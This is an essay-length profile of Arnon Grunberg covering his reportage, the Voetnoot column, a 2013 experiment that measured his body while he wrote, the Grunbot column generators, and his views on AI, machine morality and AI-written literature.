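An embedded writer eats, sleeps and travels with the permission of the people he writes about, so he has reasons to please them, and he mostly sees what they show him. According to *Afghanistan* (2006), the Dutch defence ministry gave its soldiers a special edition of the first Afghan report for Christmas. Grunberg and de Volkskrant also ran writing workshops for Dutch soldiers in 2007 and 2008. A critic could easily conclude from the gift and the workshops that he had become part of the army's entertainment.

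Grunberg's best answer to doubts about his independence is an interview with a general that the ministry tried to keep out of the paper. He had it printed anyway, arguing that the general knew whom he was talking to and that a spokeswoman had been in the room. The Christmas book is hardly flattering either, since it calls war a form of active tourism. When Grunberg asks some pilots whether there are any kicks to be had in Afghanistan, a ministry spokesman answers first and praises the bingo evenings. Grunberg prints that exchange too. Publishing such material lets readers see the ministry intervene, but it does not bring him any closer to the Afghans.

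Others have doubted his accuracy. The critic Max Pam asked how exact the descriptions in *Kamermeisjes en soldaten* were, and Grunberg replied that it would be appalling if readers thought he went to Iraq to make things up. He pointed to ten families near Utrecht whom he had visited for the newspaper, and who could read his pieces and respond by email. Nine approved. One family called him a sourpuss, which, he said, is not the same as a liar. Their responses are decent evidence that he doesn't invent things, but they don't show that he is independent of his hosts, because flattering pieces would have got the same result.

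Arnold Heumakers made a more personal criticism in his review of *De mensheid zij geprezen*, calling Grunberg a voyeur who hides behind irony while his characters suffer for his insights. Van Dijk takes up this criticism in discussing the reports. Heumakers preferred the novelist W.F. Hermans, who dared to cut into his own flesh. Grunberg used the same expression in 2020 about his report on love and sex in the American West, which had become an account of his breakup with his girlfriend Roos during the journey. She read it, agreed to publication and wrote a reply that is included in the book, an opportunity the chambermaids in Bavaria did not have.

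### *Voetnoot*

Grunberg had been a columnist for as long as he had been a novelist. From 1994 he wrote in the VPRO Gids, a broadcasting weekly, under his middle name, Yasha. According to Van Dijk, those columns became less provocative and more political over the years. For NRC Handelsblad he wrote travel columns and serials, including one about a waiter in an American restaurant. From 2001 the Flemish weekly Humo ran his open letters. In one of them he compared people to down duvets, which have to be shaken up before they give any warmth. He hoped for answers to the letters but didn't always get them.

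One column from those years did Grunberg lasting damage. On 11 September 2001 he wrote from New York that he was worried about where he could eat well that evening, and pointedly expressed no horror at the attacks. Van Dijk and Vaessens describe how critics held this against him. The literary historian Frits van Oostrom found it morally and aesthetically repulsive. Grunberg later did much the same in Kandahar, where he wrote about cheese and doughnuts alongside the war. But there he had room to make the reader fond of Sergeant Jordy, and the appetite he described was not his own.

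*Voetnoot* ("Footnote") began on the front page of de Volkskrant on 29 March 2010 and appeared daily for eight years. In the first column, Grunberg announced that he wanted to provide the human comedy with footnotes. He later wrote, in a note on the collected edition, *Alle Voetnoten*, that the column probably appealed to readers because it was short enough even for people who have trouble concentrating on a text. The title suited a column printed on the same page as the day's news, which presumably meant he had less to explain.

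The column is so short that much depends on a single sentence. On 23 August 2017 Grunberg wrote that what matters in the end is that you "relate to the suffering of the other", a line that the profile on the literary-history website treats as a summary of his duty as a writer. The Dutch verb, *zich verhouden tot*, only means taking up some position towards a thing, so the line is less of a moral than it sounds. Grunberg asks readers only not to pretend that the suffering has nothing to do with them. He doesn't ask them to relieve it or even to share it, and he leaves them to work out how to respond.

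In the last *Voetnoot*, of 16 May 2018, Grunberg wrote that only one thing is worse than being replaceable, and that is being irreplaceable. He was also refusing a compliment in advance, since a farewell column invites people to say that nobody could take the writer's place. The narrator of *Blauwe maandagen* had thought people as replaceable as plastic bags, and at forty-seven Grunberg had come to find some comfort in that idea.

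Shortly before *Voetnoot* began, Van Dijk observed that Grunberg writes aphorisms but is never dogmatic, because he follows every claim with its opposite. A daily column suits such a writer because he can leave the opposite for the next day, whereas in a book the two appear closer together. Nijgh & Van Ditmar published selections in 2012 and 2014, as *Voetnoot* (2010) lists, and the full collection in 2018.

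### Presenter, columnist and guest writer

Grunberg presented *RAM*, an arts programme on VPRO television, in 2004 and 2005. Since 2024 he has presented *Het Filosofisch Kwintet*, a television discussion programme that he also takes to theatres. In June 2026 he said in NPO Radio 1's *Arnon Grunberg over Het Filosofisch Kwintet* that whenever a guest mentions a philosopher, he quickly explains who that is, because a gardener should be able to follow the conversation. He also said in the interview that he had once qualified as an estate agent in New York, the job Ewald Krieg ends up with in *Figuranten*. He had no plans to sell houses and only wanted to get to know estate agents.

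Since January 2026 he has also written a monthly column for de Kanttekening, a Dutch opinion outlet. According to *Nieuwe columnserie in de Kanttekening* (2026), the first column is about Donald Trump's policies and the old world order, which the Canadian prime minister Mark Carney had described as a corpse. Another is about a dinner with an Iranian scientist.

Grunberg was a guest writer at Delft in 2005 and Leiden in 2008, and the Vrije Universiteit in Amsterdam made him its writer in residence for 2019/20. Covid disrupted the second half of that year, and he did not want to teach by video. He is back for 2026/27, the first writer to hold the post twice. He told the university paper Advalvas (*Vrije Schrijver Arnon Grunberg*, 2026) that he hopes students will say things in his classes that they wouldn't dare to say elsewhere. The first time, he had meant to approach the university as he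 had the slaughterhouse and the Bavarian hotel, as a code to crack, but he now thinks he misjudged the job. To do it properly, he would also have to follow the other faculties and the board. He once did something similar at the Dutch central bank, where, he said, people found it very frightening.

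## How artificial intelligence came into his writing

In November 2013 Grunberg let scientists set up equipment in his New York apartment and watch him write a novella. He connected the experiment with his reporting, recalling that he had been "embedded" with psychiatric patients that summer and was now the one under observation, DutchNews reported in *Neurologists help writer to demystify creative process* (2013). The novella's title, *Het bestand* (2015), can mean either a computer file or a ceasefire. Computers recorded almost everything he did at his desk, but no program wrote any of the text. A later experiment, Grunbot, used programs that imitated his writing, and in 2022 he gave a long interview about what machines should and shouldn't decide.

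### Nine days with electrodes

Grunberg and his publisher started the project, according to the University of Rochester's *Arnon Grunberg's "The Quantified Writer" Project*. He wanted to know what readers experience and whether novels do them any good, and he played devil's advocate by suggesting that literature might be bad for people. The scientists, several of them from the Dutch applied research institute TNO, were considering e-books that would respond to a reader's emotions by adding music or even changing the plot. The ultimate aim, according to Waag's *Hack the Brain interview Arnon Grunberg*, was to find out whether readers feel what the writer felt at a given passage.

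*Toward physiological indices of emotional state driving future ebook interactivity* (Van Erp and colleagues, 2016) describes how a cap with 28 electrodes recorded Grunberg's brain waves, two more electrodes recorded his heartbeat, and a pair on his fingers measured electrical changes in the skin. One camera filmed the room and another his face, while software logged his screen and every keystroke. An experimenter sat in the apartment throughout and noted when Grunberg answered an email or took a phone call. On paper, Grunberg marked how pleasant and how agitated he felt, and ticked emotions from a list of twenty that included awe, shame and sexual desire. He did the same for the passage he had just written.

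The measurements covered nine consecutive days, beginning on the day he started the novella. This must have been in the autumn of 2013, although Van Erp and colleagues give the month as November 2014. DutchNews announced the experiment a year before that, and Noldus' *Measuring creativity at the GrunbergLab*, an account by one of the later test readers, also gives the 2013 date.

Each morning began with an exercise. Grunberg rested for a minute with his eyes open and a minute with them closed. He was then shown six pictures, one at a time. For each, he had two minutes to write a paragraph, as if for his novel, expressing a prescribed emotion: disgust, fear, sadness, amusement, contentment or excitement. Then he rested again. The scientists hoped to learn from these paragraphs how each emotion showed in his body, and then to look for the same patterns in the hours he spent on the novella.

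They trained a program on eight of the days and tested it on the ninth, repeating this until they had tested it on every day. Using brain waves alone, it correctly distinguished writing from resting 92 per cent of the time. A program that always answered "writing" would have been right 60 per cent of the time, because there were 54 writing periods and 36 rests. Heart and skin signals alone gave 71 per cent. The program relied most on slow waves at the front of the head, where eye movements also show up, and people move their eyes more when typing than when sitting still, so the 92 per cent is less impressive than it looks. Without those slow waves the score was still 88 per cent, but part of that may have come from a clenched jaw.

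The scientists tried to detect the emotions by separating pleasant from unpleasant paragraphs and calm from agitated ones. They used different signals and two kinds of program but never did better than chance, so they could not analyse the novella this way either. Software that reads facial expressions found no difference between the emotions. It classified his face as neutral about 30 per cent of the time, sad 25 per cent and angry 20 per cent.

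Van Erp and colleagues suggest one possible explanation: Grunberg doesn't feel an emotion when he writes about it, and writing is mainly an intellectual task for him. In a later conversation, he confirmed that this was possible. It would fit someone who has written a daily column for years, but the exercise is poor evidence for it, because hardly anyone could work up real disgust on demand in two minutes, with a stranger in the room, and then switch to contentment. The researchers concede that these conditions may have brought out a controlled kind of creativity, as in solving a set problem, and that they may have had too little data. In PeerJ's *Review History*, one reviewer supports publication, while another is unimpressed by the revision and finds its treatment of earlier research inadequate.

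Grunberg's own questionnaire answers were more informative. He began the day cheerful, optimistic and absorbed in his work. All three feelings declined as he wrote, then levelled off or recovered in the evening. He got used to the cap but found the cameras more disturbing.

For the second stage, people came to a laboratory in Amsterdam to read *Het bestand* before it was published. The test reader in Noldus's account wore sensors on the hand, rib, chest and head and couldn't relax at first, but partly forgot the sensors once absorbed in the story. By then, hundreds of people had read the opening chapters there. For the main analysis, 57 readers finished the book, and the researchers compared their responses to emotionally intense and calmer sections. The readers' hearts beat more slowly during the intense sections, and their breathing and brain waves also differed. Using a model fitted to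 each reader, the researchers could tell the two kinds of section apart with up to 72 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

The researchers found some trace of emotion in the readers and none in Grunberg, but the comparison wasn't fair because the readers responded to whole sections of a story, while Grunberg had two minutes and a picture. The e-book that reacts to its reader was also still some way off, because most of the signals changed as people went on reading and the researchers could correct for this only once they had all the data.

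### Grunbot

The programmer Hay Kranen wanted to know whether a computer could write *Voetnoot*. He explains in *Grunbot*, a page on haykranen.nl, that he trained two programs, a Markov chain and a neural network, on all 2,000 columns and had them generate hundreds of new ones. Grunberg then read some of the best aloud in a video. Kranen gives no date, but he writes of the column as still running, so he must have made Grunbot before it ended in May 2018. De Volkskrant comes out six days a week, so Grunberg would have reached 2,000 columns in the second half of 2016. Around the same time, the novelist Ronald Giphart wrote a new chapter for Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot* with a computer program, according to DutchNews' *Dutch writer and robot write fiction together* (2017).

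A Markov chain, the simpler of Kranen's two programs, chooses each word by looking only at the word or few words before it. Suppose that it has three sentences to learn from:

- The waiter loves the guest.
- The guest loves the soup.
- The soup is cold.

The program counts which word follows which. "The" occurs five times, followed twice by "guest", twice by "soup" and once by "waiter". After "the", it therefore picks "guest" and "soup" with a probability of two in five each, and "waiter" with a probability of one in five. "Loves" is always followed by "the". After "guest", a full stop and "loves" are equally likely, as are a full stop and "is" after "soup".

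Starting from "the", such a program can produce "The waiter loves the guest loves the soup is cold." Every pair of neighbouring words in that sentence occurs in the examples. The sentence is nonsense because when the program reaches the second "loves", it has no record that the sentence already has a verb. If it looks back three or four words instead of one, the result will read more smoothly. But most sequences of four words occur only once in 2,000 columns, so the program will mostly copy passages from Grunberg's columns.

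A neural network replaces this table of counts with a large set of adjustable numbers, which turn the text so far into a probability for each possible continuation. During training, the computer repeatedly compares these predictions with what Grunberg wrote and changes the numbers slightly to make the real continuation more likely. Words that appear in similar surroundings end up with similar effects, so what the network has learned about waiters can also improve its predictions about chambermaids. Kranen calls his network "recursive", but the abbreviation he uses, RNN, normally stands for a recurrent neural network, the usual kind for text in those years. A recurrent network updates a kind of memory at every step, so the word "waiter" at the start of a sentence can still influence the verb ten words later.

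This memory was short, however, and Kranen's network had to learn both Dutch and Grunberg's style from the same 2,000 short columns. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was trained on hundreds of billions of words, according to Neerlandistiek's *Een reis naar de eenhoorns met AI* (2022). A large language model like the one behind ChatGPT has already learned a great deal of Dutch before it is prompted to imitate a particular columnist.

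The video doesn't show how good Kranen's programs were, because somebody had thrown away most of what they produced. *Voetnoot* was also easy to imitate. A very short column by a writer of aphorisms has to hold together for only a few sentences, and readers who know Grunberg will take a sudden leap for wit. It must also have helped that he read the text himself. Critics had once recognised him by his style as the writer behind Marek van der Jagt, but in the Grunbot video viewers saw his face and heard his voice, though he hadn't written the text.

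### Chance, mercy and the Nobel Prize

Grunberg also discussed the future in de Volkskrant, in an article called "Laat de beslissers beslissen" ("Let the Deciders Decide") and a two-part podcast. According to *De Volkskrant*, an undated notice on his website, his guest in the second part was Vanessa Evers, a professor of robotics. A fuller record of his views is TNO's *Arnon Grunberg on AI, creativity and morality*, an interview from 27 September 2022 with Peter Werkhoven, the institute's chief scientific officer. The two had begun the conversation over dinner some years before.

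Werkhoven asked how people could teach machines to behave morally. Grunberg replied that a machine that makes moral decisions would have to be free, and that people shouldn't want that. He compared morality with chess, which he considers creative because good players make choices that never look entirely rational to a machine. He said the computer simply runs through all the possibilities, but no chess computer can do that. There are already 400 possible positions after each side has made one move, and the number soon becomes unmanageable. Programs examine some lines of play, drop others and estimate how promising the resulting positions are. The best programs play moves that strong human players find strange and only later understand. The example therefore doesn't show that creativity needs free will, though moral responsibility may still need it.

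His argument about self-driving cars is better. If a car must hit either an elderly man or a mother with her child, a programmer could reason that the man has only five years left to live. Grunberg objects that this undermines the principle that everyone has the same rights, regardless of age. The harm would also begin long before any accident, because old people, or people with a criminal record, would go out knowing that cars were programmed to hit them first. Germany's 2017 ethics rules for automated driving likewise forbid ranking victims by age.

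Werkhoven suggested that a society could think through such situations calmly in advance, and that this would be better than a driver's panic. Grunberg preferred to leave them to chance, "how accidents already happen". But he added that the driver "thinks and makes a decision", and a driver with time to think may well swerve away from the child. In that case people already rank lives by age, only without writing it down. Grunberg has shown that a car shouldn't rank people. Engineers could still program it for such cases by telling it to brake as hard as possible regardless of who is in front of it, or to draw lots. Grunberg came close to this himself when he said that a machine should sometimes be able to let fate decide. He also expected people to accept "the odd ethical imperfection" quickly if there were fewer accidents.

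Grunberg carries a die in his pocket and lets it make some of his decisions. He said it reminds him that he isn't fully in command of himself and offers a way out of an "unbearable responsibility". Later in the interview he warned scientists against using AI in much the same way. People used to leave decisions to the gods, and he feared that AI would become the next scapegoat, with people saying, "It was AI that did it." For the time being, he said, "we are the ones who did it." The two remarks are compatible, since Werkhoven had asked about the die only for very simple matters, and nobody is likely to blame a die for the choice of a restaurant. Still, Grunberg evidently knows the temptation he is warning against. His warning also holds up well because it applies however clever the machines are, and they become easier to hide behind the more often they are right.

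A court has to explain its sentence, and in Grunberg's view a machine could be a fair judge only if it could also say that it might have decided otherwise. A machine programmed always to be merciful would not be merciful, because mercy means sometimes departing from the rule. Adding a random element would not make it merciful either, because a prisoner released by lottery has only been lucky. Grunberg could imagine a merciful machine only if it could consider a choice so inhuman that it would rather destroy itself than choose. He concluded that a machine would need to be able to suffer before it could replace a judge.

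He gives no real argument for that last step. Human judges show mercy to people whose suffering they have never shared, and a machine might understand suffering without feeling any. The demand is also stricter than any he made of his *Voetnoot* readers. He may have wanted the machine to have something at stake, like a judge who must live with a sentence afterwards.

He was less protective of literature. He had once predicted that a machine would win the Nobel Prize in sixty or seventy years, and he could still well imagine it, though he wasn't sure of the date. He thought it would topple humanity from its throne and force people to become "immensely humble". He said that anyone who believed machines could write novels might also believe they would become our masters, as we are the masters of pets and livestock. He thought machines were held back for the moment because language is too illogical,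 irregular and ambiguous for them to grasp and reproduce.

ChatGPT came out two months later. The day after its release, the writer in Neerlandistiek reported that it could hold a conversation in every language the writer knew at all well. Irregularity is a serious obstacle for a programmer writing down the rules of a language, but much less of one for a program that learns from examples, because an irregular verb is one more pattern in the text, and usually a very common one. Grunberg knew machine prose mainly through Grunbot, so he had good reason to think irregularity was a bigger obstacle than it was.

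### Machine prose in 2026

By 2026 the debate among Dutch writers and editors had moved from whether a machine could write a publishable text to whether anybody should publish one. In November the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* adopted a protocol that rejects writing with AI altogether. The novelist Walter van den Berg argued in favour of writing with AI, as Van Bruggen (2026) reported in *De Groene Amsterdammer wijst schrijven met AI volledig af in nieuw protocol*. The technology entrepreneur Alexander Klöpping had also defended it, claiming that AI could only improve prose. In *Alleen luie schrijvers gebruiken geen AI*, Vanwijnsberghe (2026) replied by asking whether Klöpping had ever read a novel by A.F.Th. van der Heijden.

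Meijen (2025) had expected AI to make less of an impression on literature, since the systems of the time had trouble producing anything surprising. He was more worried about writers, who he suspected were getting worse at finding a word or a plot turn when stuck, just as people got worse at mental arithmetic when they stopped practising it. The models have improved a great deal since then, which weakens his first point. It also makes his worry about writers more pressing, because better models are more tempting to use.

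In the interview Grunberg said that an artist needn't explain a creative decision because "the product speaks for itself". By that reasoning, a story's quality doesn't depend on who or what wrote it. *De Groene*'s rule, however, concerns where a text comes from, which is hard to check. In October 2026 the blog GeenStijl reported in *Joost Zwagerman draAIt zich om in zijn graf* that detection software had flagged work by finalists for an essay prize. Such software makes mistakes, so its results can't prove whether a particular writer used AI.

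When OpenAI showed a short story by one of its models in 2025, the novelist Jeanette Winterson took it seriously. Torment Nexus' *Can OpenAI do creative writing?* quotes her as writing that machines can't feel but can be "taught what feeling feels like". Under Grunberg's standard for art, that could be enough for a machine to win the Nobel Prize in Literature well before the 2080s, if the Swedish Academy were willing. Being taught this would not meet his standard for judges, even for sentencing a shoplifter.
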